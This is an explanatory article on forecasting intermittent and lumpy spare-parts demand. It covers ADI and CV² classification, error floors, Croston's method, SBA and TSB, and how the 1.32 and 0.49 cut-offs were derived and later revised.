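# Forecasting intermittent and lumpy demand: what variability, zero periods and autocorrelation say about difficulty

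## What makes a demand series intermittent or lumpy?

Demand forecasting means estimating how much of a product customers will ask for in a coming day, week or month, usually to decide how much to keep in stock. Most textbook methods suit products that sell in fairly similar amounts every period, such as milk in a supermarket. A bearing for an old pump may instead sell nothing for five months, then two units, then nothing again until a workshop orders twenty. Forecasters call demand intermittent when some periods have no demand, and lumpy when the orders that do arrive also vary widely in size.

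Spare parts are the standard example of intermittent demand. Boylan and Syntetos (2021), in *Intermittent Demand Forecasting*, describe them as often the most difficult items to forecast, and connect this difficulty with waste, because repairing a machine is an attractive alternative to scrapping it only if the parts are readily available. Sales records for single products in single shops are similar, because even a popular chain sells some of its products only occasionally in any one branch.

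Demand is intermittent or lumpy partly because of who the customers are and how they order. *Forecasting of Intermittent Demand*, a doctoral thesis (Syntetos, 2001), draws on earlier work on industrial markets to explain that periods with no demand become more common as customers become fewer and order less often, and that order sizes become uneven when a few large customers buy alongside many small ones. Supply chains can also make demand lumpy. If a shop sells one unit a day but restocks in boxes of fifty, its warehouse receives no orders for seven weeks and then an order for fifty. *A Classification Approach for Selecting Forecasting Techniques for Intermittent Demand* (Varghese and Rossetti, 2008) studies the US Navy's repair network, where the upper levels see demand for a part only when the lower levels have failed to repair a broken one.

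### Five numbers from twelve months

Take an invented record of one part over a year:

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Eight of the twelve months have no demand, so the share of zero periods is 67%. The demand probability p, the chance that a month has any demand, is one third.

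The average demand interval (ADI) is the mean number of periods from one non-zero demand to the next. In a 12-month series with demand in months 2, 5, 9 and 12, the gaps are 3, 4 and 3 months, so the ADI is 3.33. The common shortcut 1/p, where p is the share of periods with demand, gives 3.0 because it also counts the two months up to the first demand as an interval. The difference shrinks as the record gets longer.

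The squared coefficient of variation of the sizes (CV² of sizes) measures how uneven the orders are, leaving out the zeros. The sizes 2, 10, 3 and 1 have a mean of 4. Their squared distances from that mean are 4, 36, 1 and 9, which average 12.5, and 12.5 divided by 4² is 0.78. Many programs divide the sum of squares by three rather than four, which gives 1.04. This result is a third higher because there are only four orders.

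The whole-series CV is the standard deviation of all twelve months, zeros included, divided by their mean. Here it is 2.78 / 1.33 = 2.08. It depends on the zeros as well as the order sizes. If all four orders had been for 4 units, the CV² of sizes would be zero, but the whole-series CV would still be 1.41.

Autocorrelation is the correlation of a series with its own values a fixed number of periods earlier, called the lag. The lag-1 autocorrelation here is the sum of the eleven products of neighbouring months' deviations from the mean of 1.33, divided by the sum of all twelve squared deviations. This gives −21.8 / 92.7, or about −0.24. The value is negative because no two months with demand were neighbours. Chance alone easily produces a value of that size in a twelve-month record.

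Behind these numbers is a simple way of writing demand, which goes back to the operational researcher J. D. Croston in 1972:

demand = occurrence × size

Occurrence is 1 in a month with any demand and 0 otherwise, and size is the quantity in the months where occurrence is 1. In month 5, occurrence is 1 and size is 10, while in month 6, occurrence is 0 and size is undefined. Average demand per month is p, the share of months with demand, times the mean size, here ⅓ × 4 = 1.33. The share of zeros and the ADI describe occurrence, the CV² of sizes describes size, and the CV of the whole series depends on both.

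### The four classes and their borders

A widely used scheme sorts demand by ADI and CV² of sizes, with one border on each:

| | CV² of sizes below 0.49 | CV² of sizes 0.49 or more |
|---|---|---|
| **ADI below 1.32** | smooth | erratic |
| **ADI 1.32 or more** | intermittent | lumpy |

Smooth and erratic demand both occur in nearly every period, but the amounts are similar in smooth demand and vary a lot in erratic demand. Intermittent and lumpy demand both skip periods, but the amounts are fairly even in intermittent demand and uneven in lumpy demand. The invented record, with an ADI of 3.33 and a CV² of 0.78, is lumpy. Under the rules in R Documentation's *Classify time series of the particular items*, the help page of a software package for retail sales data, a series exactly on a border between classes belongs to the higher class.

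The ADI cutoff of 1.32 means demand in 1/1.32 = 76% of periods, so a product counts as intermittent once about 24% of its periods have no demand. The CV² cutoff of 0.49 means that the standard deviation of the order sizes is 70% of their mean. Both cutoffs come from a comparison of forecasting methods in *On the categorization of demand patterns* (Syntetos, Boylan and Croston, 2005). *Intermittent time series forecasting* (Damato, Rubattu and colleagues, 2026) points out that they were never a definition of intermittency, and instead calls a series intermittent if it contains at least one zero.

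Other definitions refer to "many" zero periods, or to intervals "considerably larger" than one period, without giving a threshold. Practitioners have set different thresholds. Varghese and Rossetti found one rule that requires at least 30% zeros, another from US Navy inventory managers that amounts to 30–40%, and a third that requires an average interval above 1.25 review periods, which means more than 20% zeros. A part with no demand in a quarter of its months is therefore intermittent under the 20% and 24% rules but not under the other two. Varghese and Rossetti used "intermittent" to mean hard to forecast. In one of their simulated comparisons, the "most intermittent" series had zeros in fewer than 10% of periods and was labelled that way because its order sizes were uneven.

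The word "intermittent" also has a broad and a narrow sense, which causes a good deal of trouble. In the broad sense, it describes any demand with zero periods, so, as Syntetos puts it, lumpy demand is always intermittent, but intermittent demand is not always lumpy. In the narrow sense, it names a class in the table that excludes lumpy series.

Slow-moving demand has a low average per period because orders are rare, small, or both. It can occur without any zero periods, as with a part that sells one unit every month, and intermittent demand can have a high average, as with a part that sells 500 units every third month. The older cut-offs are arbitrary here too. Syntetos lists cut-offs of at most two units a year, fewer than three a year at British Steel, and fewer than ten over the time a delivery takes, and asks why the last should be ten rather than nine or eleven.

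Count data are whole numbers. Most intermittent series are counts because the items are sold in whole units, but a record of cable sold by the metre can contain many zeros without being a count. The distinction affects the choice of probability distribution. Snyder, Ord and Beaumont (2012), in *Forecasting the intermittent demand for slow-moving inventories*, consider a continuous distribution suitable when the average order is large and a discrete one more appropriate when it is small. Low volumes are common. Of 2,509 car parts with complete monthly records over 51 months, only 1,046 had demand in at least ten months and some demand near both the start and the end of the record.

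### Zeros that are not demand

All of this assumes that every zero is natural, meaning that nobody wanted the product in that period. A zero is artificial if it has another cause, such as an empty shelf, a closed shop, or a missing value entered as 0.

Stockouts distort the record most, because sales records show what the business sold, not what people asked for. Suppose that in the invented record the order for ten units in month 5 emptied the shelf, and new stock arrived at the start of month 9. The zeros in months 6, 7 and 8 then give no information about demand. Without them, five of nine months are zero, which is 56% rather than 67%, and average demand is 16/9 = 1.78 units a month rather than 1.33. A forecaster who uses all twelve months will order a quarter too little, which makes another stockout, and more false zeros, more likely.

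Closures are easier to handle. A shop that shuts on Sundays has a zero one day in seven, but the forecaster knows those dates in advance and can drop them. Recording errors are harder to spot because a missing entry stored as 0 looks exactly like a day with no demand. A long run of zeros at the end of a record may reflect a real lack of demand and still mark the end of the old pattern. Snyder, Ord and Beaumont note that demand for a part can rise as the machines that use it age, then fall as those machines go out of service.

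### Two artificial series and some real ones

Two invented products, Series A and Series B, allow formulas to be checked against known answers. In both, each month has a 30% chance of demand, independently of other months, and the mean order size is 5. Average demand is therefore 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 units a month, the ADI is 1/0.3 = 3.33, and the autocorrelation of the underlying process is zero at every lag. Only the spread of the order sizes differs. In Series A, the size variance is 4, so the CV² of sizes is 4/25 = 0.16 and the series is intermittent. In Series B, the variance is 25, so the CV² is 1.0 and the series is lumpy, with many small orders and an occasional one for 15 or 20. The whole-series CV is 1.69 for A and 2.38 for B.

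Order sizes need their own measure because zero periods can also make demand more variable. Under an older definition, demand is erratic when the standard deviation of demand per period exceeds the average. Series A easily meets that definition purely because of its zeros, although its orders are quite even.

The table shows the two series alongside real data. The first four real collections come from *fable.intermittent* (Damato, Zambon and colleagues, 2026), which gives the median ADI and CV² across series. The last covers an operator's live spare-parts contract and comes from *Accuracy Is Not Service* (Chin, Cheng and Gunawan, 2026).

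| Data | Period | Zeros | ADI | CV² of sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series A | month | 70% | 3.33 | 0.16 |
| Series B | month | 70% | 3.33 | 1.00 |
| Royal Air Force spare parts (5,000 series) | month | 90% | 10.50 | 0.46 |
| Walmart products (280) | day | 51% | 2.06 | 0.37 |
| Car parts (3,000) | month | 22% | 1.26 | 0.35 |
| Pasta products (118) | day | 24% | 1.25 | 0.61 |
| Industrial spare parts (4,558) | month | 70% | 4.04 | 2.46 |

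The Royal Air Force parts are the extreme case for zeros. At 90%, a typical part has about eight months with demand in seven years, so its CV² of sizes rests on about eight numbers. The industrial panel has the same share of zeros as Series A and B and far more uneven orders than either. The car parts, by contrast, are barely intermittent: their median ADI of 1.26 lies just above the 1.25 rule and just below 1.32. (Another well-known set of monthly car parts is much sparser, with an average ADI of 5.6.)

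These profiles depend on how the analyst summarises the data. The Royal Air Force parts have a median CV² of 0.46, which puts the collection just inside the intermittent class, but the average of 0.6 that Damato, Rubattu and colleagues report for the same parts would make it lumpy. The length of the time period also matters. The Walmart figures are daily, and a product with many days of zero demand has fewer months of zero demand.

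### What the forecast is for

Planners forecast demand for spare parts, such as pump bearings, to decide how much stock to hold until the next delivery can arrive. This wait, the replenishment lead time, often lasts months. Chin and colleagues assume a six-month lead time and a monthly stock review, so each order has to cover seven months of demand. The planner needs the total over those seven months, and the month in which demand occurs matters much less.

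A point forecast is a single number for future demand, such as its mean or median. For Series A, the mean forecast for next month is 1.5 units, although no customer will order that amount, and the median forecast is 0 because demand is zero in 70% of months. A predictive distribution gives a probability to every possible demand. For Series A, it gives 70% to zero and spreads the other 30% over sizes around 5.

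Over seven months the mean forecast is 10.5 units for both Series A and Series B. A planner who stocks only that much will run out of both fairly often, and the extra stock needed differs between them. The textbook formula that Chin and colleagues use adds a multiple of the standard deviation of demand to the mean. For a 90% target the multiple is 1.28, which gives a stock of about 19 units for Series A and 23 for Series B. These figures are approximate because the formula assumes that demand follows a bell curve, while both series have an 8% chance (0.7⁷) of no orders in the whole seven months. A full predictive distribution avoids this assumption. The planner can read off its 90% quantile, the stock level that demand will stay within nine times out of ten. Damato and colleagues give an economic reason for using a quantile instead of the mean, because running out and overstocking rarely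 cost the same.

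## How much forecast error do zeros and uneven order sizes make unavoidable?

Suppose a forecaster knows that Series A has a 30% chance of demand each month and that its orders average 5 units with a variance of 4. The mean forecast for next month is 1.5 units, but actual demand will be either zero or about 5 units, so the forecast will miss either way. The error that remains even when the forecaster knows the process exactly is the error floor, and a few lines of algebra give its size.

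### From order sizes to the floor

The mean order size is μ and the variance of the sizes is σ². Mean demand is then pμ, where p is the chance of an order.

The variance of any quantity is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean. For the orders, this makes the mean squared size σ² + μ². Months without demand add nothing, so the mean squared demand over all months is p(σ² + μ²). Subtracting the square of the mean gives

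variance of demand = p(σ² + μ²) − p²μ²

Dividing by the squared mean, p²μ², gives the squared whole-series CV, and μ drops out:

squared whole-series CV = (1 + CV² of sizes) / p − 1

Syntetos takes the same variance from Croston's 1972 paper. It holds for any distribution of order sizes.

If the forecast is the same number f every month, the mean squared error is the variance of demand plus (f − pμ)². The second term is zero when f equals mean demand, pμ. No forecast can reduce the variance term, because the months are independent and past demand gives no information about the next month. The standard deviation of demand is therefore the lowest root mean squared error (RMSE) any forecaster can reach, and dividing it by mean demand gives the whole-series CV. For Series A, the variance is 0.3 × 29 − 2.25 = 6.45. Forecasting 0 every month raises the mean squared error to 8.70, and forecasting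 5, the size of a typical order, raises it to 18.70.

The table adds a smooth series that has the same orders as Series A but no months without demand.

| | Smooth series | Series A | Series B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean demand | 5.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Variance | 4.00 | 6.45 | 12.75 |
| Standard deviation | 2.00 | 2.54 | 3.57 |
| Error floor relative to mean demand | 0.40 | 1.69 | 2.38 |

Even a perfect forecaster of Series A has a typical error of 169% of mean demand, against 40% for the smooth series.

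The formulas also fit real records. *Forecasting intermittent inventory demands* (Syntetos, Babai and Gardner, 2015) describes 3,055 electronic spare parts with a median interval of 2.6 months between orders, a median order size of 5.9 and a standard deviation of order size of 6.2. From these, the formulas give a mean of 2.3 units a month and a standard deviation of 4.8, and the observed medians are 2.1 and 4.5. For 4,076 items of costume jewelry, counted weekly, the formulas give a mean of 0.27 and a standard deviation of 0.54, and the observed medians are 0.3 and 0.5. This agreement is not evidence that the periods are independent, because the variance formula holds for any record, regardless of the order of its values.

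The two collections have nearly the same floor, about 2.1 times mean demand for the spare parts and 2.0 for the jewelry, but for different reasons. The spare parts have very uneven order sizes and fairly short gaps between orders. The jewelry sells one or two units at a time, with more than four weeks between sales.

### Zeros and uneven sizes multiply

Moving the 1 to the other side of the formula, and writing the ADI for 1/p, shows how the two signals combine:

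1 + squared whole-series CV = ADI × (1 + CV² of sizes)

The product is 3.33 × 1.16 = 3.87 for Series A and 3.33 × 2 = 6.67 for Series B. Subtracting 1 and taking the square root gives 1.69 and 2.38 again.

Uneven order sizes raise the floor more when zeros are common, because the two factors multiply. Raising the CV² of sizes from 0.16 to 1 adds 0.84 to the squared floor if every month has demand, 2.8 if 70% of months are zero, and 8.4 if 90% are. Adding the squared CVs of occurrence and size therefore underestimates the floor. For Series B, the squared CV of occurrence is (1 − p)/p, or 2.33, and adding the CV² of sizes gives 3.33. That would put the floor at 1.83 times mean demand, but the correct figure is 2.38.

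This table gives the floor, relative to mean demand, for a range of series:

| Share of zeros | CV² of sizes 0 | 0.16 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.58 |
| 25% | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.99 | 1.29 | 1.91 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.15 | 1.41 | 1.73 | 2.45 |
| 70% | 1.53 | 1.69 | 1.99 | 2.38 | 3.27 |
| 90% | 3.00 | 3.26 | 3.73 | 4.36 | 5.83 |

Across the range found in real products, zeros can raise the error floor more than uneven order sizes can. If all orders are identical, 90% zeros produce a floor of 3.0. Without zeros, the CV² of order sizes would have to be 9 to produce the same floor, and the highest median CV² among the collections in the previous section was 2.46.

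For a single series, splitting the variance into two parts shows which signal matters more:

variance of demand = p(1 − p)μ² + pσ²

The μ² term comes from not knowing whether an order will arrive. If customers announced the months of their orders but not the amounts, only the σ² term would remain. In Series A the timing term is 5.25 and the size term is 1.20, so timing accounts for 81% of the variance, and knowing the order months would cut the error from 2.54 to 1.10. In Series B the timing term is also 5.25 but the size term is 7.50, so the error would only fall from 3.57 to 2.74.

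Dividing both parts by pμ² shows that timing contributes more error than order sizes when the share of zeros exceeds the CV² of sizes. The median Royal Air Force part has a zero share of 0.90 and a CV² of 0.46, so it is hard to forecast mainly because of timing. The median industrial spare part, with a zero share of 0.70 and a CV² of 2.46, is hard mainly because of order sizes. Their error floors are still similar, at roughly 3.7 and 3.2 times mean demand.

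### Absolute error can fall as demand gets sparser

As the share of zeros rises, the floor always rises relative to the mean, but the standard deviation can fall. If Series A keeps its order sizes and only p changes, the standard deviation is 2.00 units with demand every month, peaks at 2.90 when 42% of months are zero, then falls to 2.54 at 70%, 2.00 at 84% and 1.63 at 90%. With the more uneven orders of Series B, it is highest when there are no zeros and falls as their share rises.

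A part with 84% zeros and a part with none can both have an unavoidable RMSE of 2 units. That is 2.5 times mean demand for the sparse part, which averages 0.8 units, but only 0.4 times for the other, which averages 5. A planner who ranks products by RMSE will find many of the sparsest ones among the easiest to forecast because their demand is so low. Difficulty therefore has to be stated relative to mean demand.

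Forecast errors can mislead retailers comparing departments, even when the forecasts are equally good. Tichy, Babounikau and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Scaling-aware rating of count forecasts*, using sales data from the M5 forecasting competition. They constructed an artificial forecast for every product, shop and day so that actual sales scattered around it according to a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts whose variance equals their mean. By design, the forecast was equally good in every department. Yet one hobby department, with average sales of 0.32 units a day, had a mean absolute error of 0.24, while a food department selling 2.45 had 0.90. Relative to mean sales, the errors were 77% for hobbies and 37% for food. A manager would have tried to fix the food forecasts based on absolute error, or the hobby forecasts based on relative error, although neither needed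 fixing.

Relative error measures how hard a series is to forecast, but it is a poor measure of the forecaster's performance unless it is compared with the unavoidable error. Tichy and colleagues consider a relative error of 70% excellent for a product that sells about one unit a day, and 20% disappointing for one that sells a hundred.

Tichy and colleagues' Poisson benchmark would be too strict for lumpy demand. A Poisson series with a mean of 1.5 has a standard deviation of 1.22, less than half the floor for Series A. They consider the benchmark reasonable for groceries, partly because about 87.5% of the items sold at the British supermarket chain Sainsbury's are bought as single units. They rule it out for products such as bathroom tiles, which nobody buys on most days but which people buy in large numbers when they renovate a bathroom.

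### What a short record adds

Real forecasters do not know p or the mean order size and have to estimate mean demand from the record. If periods are independent, the standard error of an average over n periods is the standard deviation divided by √n. Relative to the mean, this is

relative standard error = whole-series CV / √n

With 24 months of data, the standard error is 8% for the smooth series, 35% for Series A and 49% for Series B. For Series A, where the true mean is 1.5 units a month, an estimate of 1 or 2 would not be unusual. Reducing the standard error to 10% takes 16 months of data for the smooth series, almost 24 years for Series A and 47 years for Series B. Few companies have decades of records, and even a few years of history may be a poor guide to future demand, as Prak, Teunter and colleagues (2021) point out in *Robust compound Poisson parameter estimation for inventory control*.

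*Intermittent time series forecasting with Gaussian Processes and Tweedie likelihood* (Damato, Azzimonti and Corani, 2025) uses data on Royal Air Force parts that have only about eight demands each in 84 months. If the CV² of order sizes is 0.46, the estimate of mean monthly demand still has a relative standard error of 40% after those seven years.

Having to estimate mean demand from past data hardly affects the error of a forecast for a single month. Syntetos splits the mean squared error into the sum of the variance of demand, the variance of the estimate and the squared bias. A plain average has no bias, and its variance is 1/n of the variance of demand, so with 24 months of data the RMSE for Series A rises only from 2.54 to 2.59.

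The effect is larger over a lead time because chance highs and lows in demand partly cancel from month to month, while an estimate that is too low is too low for every month. Syntetos's formula for the lead-time error multiplies the variance of demand by the number of months, and the variance of the estimate by the square of that number. Over the seven months in the earlier stock example, the RMSE rises from 6.7 to 7.6 for Series A and from 9.4 to 10.7 for Series B. The stock needed for the 90% target rises from about 19 to 20 units for A and from 23 to 24 for B. According to *A general method for addressing forecasting uncertainty in inventory models* (Prak and Teunter, 2019), planners often treat their estimates as the true values, which leads to too little safety stock and more stockouts.

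A short record can also make a series look easier to forecast than it is. Prak and colleagues simulated a product with an average of one customer every four periods, which leaves 78% of periods without demand. They then estimated the customer rate from the mean and variance of each record, a standard method in inventory research. For the order sizes they used, this amounts to dividing 2 by the squared whole-series CV, so overestimating the rate means underestimating the CV. The true rate was 0.25, but the average estimate was 0.38 from ten periods and 0.29 from fifty. A rate of 0.38 corresponds to a CV of 2.3, compared with the true value of 2.8. This is partly because the CV of a ten-period record cannot exceed 3, which it reaches only if a single period has all the demand.

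### What the floor assumes

The whole-series CV describes the spread of any record, but it is an error floor only if periods are independent and both p and the distribution of order sizes stay constant. If demand depends on earlier demand, the record helps predict the next period, so the true floor is lower.

The floor is also lower if p changes in a way the forecaster can foresee, though often not by much. Suppose Series A had a 50% chance of demand in each month of one half of the year and 10% in the other half. Its overall mean and standard deviation would be the same as before, but a forecaster who knew each month's probability would have an RMSE of 2.33 instead of 2.54. This fivefold seasonal swing lowers the floor by only 8% because the forecaster still does not know which of the busy months will bring an order. Tichy and colleagues similarly conclude that, even with personal data on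 shoppers, a retailer would need to be nearly certain about many individual purchases to do clearly better than the Poisson limit.

Unforeseen changes, by contrast, push the actual error above the floor. Snyder, Ord and Beaumont (2010), in *Forecasting the Intermittent Demand for Slow-Moving Items*, tested for such changes in the 1,046 busier car parts mentioned earlier. For each part, they compared models with constant parameters to models whose mean drifts over time. Constant parameters were adequate for about 60% of the parts by one statistical criterion and 77% by a stricter one.

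## Where do the cut-offs 1.32 and 0.49 come from, and what do they decide?

The error floor depends only on the process that generates demand. How far a forecast's error exceeds that floor depends on which of several methods the forecaster uses to estimate mean demand from the record. The cut-offs 1.32 and 0.49 come from a comparison of these methods.

### Why ordinary smoothing overshoots after an order

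Simple exponential smoothing (SES) is a standard way to estimate mean demand. Every period, the forecaster moves the old forecast part of the way towards the latest demand:

new forecast = old forecast + α × (latest demand − old forecast)

The smoothing constant α lies between 0 and 1. With α = 0.1, each update moves the forecast a tenth of the way towards the latest observation, so a single order has a modest effect that fades over the following months.

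Suppose a part sells exactly 6 units every third month, an average of 2 a month. With α = 0.1, SES settles into a cycle of three forecasts: 2.21 just after an order, 1.99 a month later and 1.79 just before the next order. These average 2, so a planner who checks the stock every month gets the right figure on average. Many stock systems, however, check whether to reorder only just after a customer order reduces the stock. A planner with such a system always uses the first of the three forecasts, which is 11% too high.

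Croston showed in 1972 that random gaps between orders make this worse. In Syntetos's statement of the result, the forecast just after an order is too high by an average of α × (ADI − 1) times mean demand. With α = 0.1, that is 23% of mean demand for Series A. For the typical Royal Air Force part, with an ADI of 10.5, it is 95%, so the forecast would average almost twice the true demand.

### Croston's method and its bias

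Croston's method smooths the order sizes and the intervals between orders separately, then divides the smoothed size by the smoothed interval. It updates both estimates only when an order arrives.

Take a forecaster of Series A who currently has the right values, a size of 5 and an interval of 3.33, and so forecasts 1.5 units a month. The next month has no demand, and the month after that brings an order for 8. With α = 0.1, the update is:

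- size: 5 + 0.1 × (8 − 5) = 5.3
- interval: 3.33 + 0.1 × (2 − 3.33) = 3.2
- forecast: 5.3 / 3.2 = 1.66

Under SES, the forecast would fall from 1.5 to 1.35 and then rise to 2.02 over the same two months. If demand occurs in every period, the interval is always 1 and Croston's method gives the same forecasts as SES.

Croston's method did well on simulated data but brought only modest gains on real data. In one comparison of stock costs and customer service that Syntetos describes, a 52-week moving average performed better. While looking for the reason, Syntetos found a mistake in Croston's mathematics. Croston had assumed that the average of size divided by interval equals the average size divided by the average interval, but the two generally differ. For example, intervals of 1 and 5 months average 3, and 1/3 is 0.33, but the average of 1/1 and 1/5 is 0.6. Short intervals raise the forecast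 more than long ones lower it, so the forecasts are too high on average.

The extreme case is α = 1, where the forecaster uses only the latest interval. Syntetos takes a part with a mean size of 6 and a mean interval of 3, so that true demand is 2 a month. Croston's forecasts would then average 3.3, which is 65% too high. Smoothing reduces the bias, and for realistic values of α it is approximately

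bias relative to mean demand = α / (2 − α) × share of zeros

For Series A this is 3.7% with α = 0.1 and 7.8% with α = 0.2. In Syntetos's simulations the formula was accurate to within 0.2% of mean demand for every α up to 0.2.

The Syntetos–Boylan Approximation (SBA) removes most of this bias by multiplying Croston's forecast by 1 − α/2, which lowers the forecast in the example above from 1.66 to 1.57. This factor simplifies an exact correction that also depends on the ADI. It is nearly right when the intervals between demands are long, but it corrects too much when they are short, leaving the forecast too low by about α/2 × p. With α = 0.1, that is 1.5% for Series A and 5% for a series without zeros, where Croston's forecast has no bias to correct.

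Both methods have another weakness: the forecast stays the same however long the wait for the next order. Teunter, Syntetos and Babai addressed this in 2011 with a method now called TSB, after their initials. It smooths the demand probability every period, whether or not an order arrives, and multiplies it by the smoothed demand size (Kourentzes, 2014, *On Intermittent Demand Model Optimisation and Selection*). If Series A had no orders for six months, a TSB forecast with α = 0.1 would fall from 1.5 to 0.8, which helps when a part may be going out of use.

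### How the comparison produced two numbers

Earlier schemes for sorting products used cut-offs chosen to suit one company. Syntetos argued for first comparing the forecasting methods to find the conditions in which each is more accurate, then using those conditions to define the classes. The rule mentioned earlier, which requires an average interval above 1.25 periods, came from such a comparison. In 1996, Johnston and Boylan found by simulation that a Croston-type forecast was more accurate than SES above that threshold.

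Syntetos compared the methods algebraically, using the lead-time error formula from the previous section. The lead time and the variance of demand, which sets the error floor, are the same for every method, so they don't affect which of two methods has the lower error. That depends only on which method's estimate of mean demand has the smaller sum of variance and squared bias.

SBA multiplies Croston's forecast by a number below 1, so its estimates always vary less than Croston's. Which method has the smaller bias depends on the share of zeros. Croston's method can therefore be more accurate only when there are few zeros, which keeps its bias small, and when order sizes are similar, which leaves little variance for SBA to reduce.

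The simplest case is a series with no zeros. Croston's method has no bias there, and relative to squared mean demand its variance is α/(2 − α) times the CV² of sizes. SBA multiplies that variance by (1 − α/2)² and adds a squared bias of α²/4. The two methods are equally accurate when

CV² of sizes = (2 − α) / (4 − α)

With α = 0.1 this is 0.487, which rounds to 0.49. The other cut-off comes from the opposite case, where every order has the same size and only the intervals vary. The two errors are then equal at an ADI of 1.32. Syntetos worked out both cut-offs for the range of α that forecasters usually choose. Between α = 0.05 and α = 0.2, the ADI cut-off falls only from 1.32 to 1.31 and the CV² cut-off from 0.49 to 0.47.

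SBA has the lower theoretical error for any series above either cut-off. When a series is below both, either method can have the lower error. With a CV² of 0.15, for example, Croston's method is better only up to an ADI of 1.20. Syntetos called the region below both cut-offs an "area of indecision" and assigned all of it to Croston's method, because that method is better for most combinations of ADI and CV² there and the differences are small for the rest. He wrote that a formula for the true border would be welcome but was beyond the scope of the thesis.

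Syntetos and colleagues, including Croston, published the scheme in 2005 and tested it on 3,000 series from the car industry, each covering only 24 periods. As the theory predicted, Croston's method was more accurate for the smooth series and SBA was more accurate for the other three classes. The borders held for different values of α.

The derivation assumes that p is constant, that demand is independent across periods, that accuracy means squared error, and that both methods use the same α. Syntetos acknowledges that using the same α may favour some methods. This matters most in the comparison with SES, which Croston's method always wins when accuracy is measured over every month. With α = 0.1, an SES forecast is as precise as a plain average of 19 months. Croston's method smooths over orders instead, and 19 orders of Series A take more than five years to arrive, so much of its advantage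 comes from averaging over a longer period. With α = 0.03, SES would estimate the mean of Series A slightly better than Croston's method does with α = 0.1.

### The true border slopes

In 2006 Kostenko and Hyndman published the missing formula. Petropoulos and Kourentzes (2015), in *Forecast Combinations for Intermittent Demand*, give it as an approximate rule: use Croston's method if

CV² of sizes ≤ 2 − 1.5 × ADI

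and SBA otherwise. Babiloni, Cardós and colleagues (2010), in *Demand Categorisation, Forecasting, and Inventory Control for Intermittent Demand Items*, report the same line in their review. It runs from a CV² of 0.5 at an ADI of 1 to a CV² of zero at an ADI of 4/3. These two end points are the old cut-offs, 0.49 and 1.32, before the small adjustment for α. The 2005 scheme, in other words, took the two points where the border meets the axes and drew a rectangle through them. The true border cuts the rectangle roughly in half, and only the lower half belongs to Croston's method.

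The straight line is itself a simplification. For very small α, Syntetos's error formulas give the border CV² = 2/ADI − 1.5, a slight curve with the same end points that is never more than 0.04 below the line.

The correction changes the recommended method for the typical car part in the earlier table, which has an ADI of 1.26 and a CV² of 0.35. Both values are below the cut-offs, so the original scheme classes the part as smooth and recommends Croston's method. On the sloping border, the CV² limit at that ADI is only 0.11, so the recommendation becomes SBA. According to the formulas, the two methods differ in RMSE by about 0.1% for a one-month forecast.

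Syntetos, Boylan and Croston (2006) replied in *Viewpoint*, thanking Kostenko and Hyndman for their "comments and constructive criticism". Nobody had yet checked the new border against data. Heinecke, Syntetos and Wang (2013) tested it on more than 10,000 products from three industries in *Forecasting-based SKU classification*. Their work is the main evidence for the revised scheme, which, according to Petropoulos and Kourentzes, forecasts better overall than the original, though the original is simpler.

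Petropoulos and Kourentzes then applied the revised scheme to 3,810 of the Royal Air Force parts. Every part was far above the border, so the scheme selected SBA for all of them and its results were identical to those of SBA alone. The choice of method had little effect on squared error. Relative to squared mean demand, the mean squared error was 65.82 for Croston's method, 65.80 for SBA and 66.14 for SES. Bias differed more. Croston's forecasts were too high by 23% of each part's past mean and SBA's by 18%. Croston's known bias cannot exceed 5.3% at the α of 0.1 that they used, so most of the overshoot must have another cause. At this α, SBA's forecasts are always 95% of Croston's, and the gap between the two biases implies that demand in the test year was about 13% below the earlier average, a drop that choosing between these two estimators could not have corrected for.

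Petropoulos and Kourentzes changed how the scheme handles series without zeros. The revised rule still assigns SBA to such a series if its order sizes are uneven, but SBA's correction then only makes the forecast too low, so they use SES with a fitted α instead. All 3,810 parts have zeros in their monthly data, but zeros can disappear when demand is added up over longer periods. With yearly totals, 1,627 parts had none. When they averaged forecasts made at twelve period lengths, from a month to a year, the change reduced the mean absolute error from 1.704 to 1.696 times mean demand.

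Forecasters can now choose between the versions in software. R Documentation's *Time series categorisation for intermittent demand* lists the original scheme alongside exact and approximate forms of both revisions. The exact forms take more computing because the program has to fit SBA to each series first.

### Four names, one decision

The cut-offs don't measure how hard a product is to forecast, because they come from a calculation in which the error floor cancels out, and that floor is by far the larger part of the difficulty. The four classes still look like a scale from easy (smooth) to hard (lumpy), and Syntetos encourages that reading by describing smooth products as raising no significant forecasting difficulties.

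The following table gives the RMSE for the two running examples with α = 0.1, from Syntetos's formulas:

| | Error floor | SES | Croston | SBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series A, one month | 2.540 | 2.606 | 2.560 | 2.558 |
| Series B, one month | 3.571 | 3.663 | 3.600 | 3.597 |
| Series A, seven months | 6.72 | 7.86 | 7.09 | 7.05 |
| Series B, seven months | 9.45 | 11.05 | 9.97 | 9.92 |

Choosing SBA over Croston's method reduces the error by 0.1% for one month ahead and by 0.6% over a seven-month lead time, where errors in the estimated mean add up. The errors for the two series differ by about 40% whichever method is used. The choice has a larger effect on the smooth series from the previous section, which has no zeros. There, SBA's error over seven months is 2.6% higher than that of Croston's method.

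The classes also do not rank series by their floor. A series with an ADI of 1.31 and a CV² of 0.48 is smooth and has a floor of 0.97 times mean demand, while a series with an ADI of 1.33 and identical orders is intermittent and has a floor of 0.57. Series B is lumpy and has a floor of 2.38, but the median Royal Air Force part is intermittent and has a floor of about 3.7. Someone who sets aside the lumpy products as the hardest would miss the Air Force parts.

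The scheme recommends SBA for erratic, intermittent and lumpy series, and a different method only for smooth ones. Two classes would therefore be enough to choose the estimator, although the three names describe real differences between products.

The position of the cut-offs depends on which methods are in the comparison. Syntetos compared several pairs, including a version of Croston's method with the exact bias correction in place of SBA's simplified one:

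| Methods compared | Better above the cut-offs | ADI | CV² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croston and SBA | SBA | 1.32 | 0.49 |
| SES and SBA, all months | SBA | 1.20 | 0.49 |
| SES and SBA, only after orders | SBA | 1.33 | 0.49 |
| SES and Croston, only after orders | Croston | 1.34 | 0.28 |
| Croston and exact correction | exact correction | 1.65 | 1.17 |

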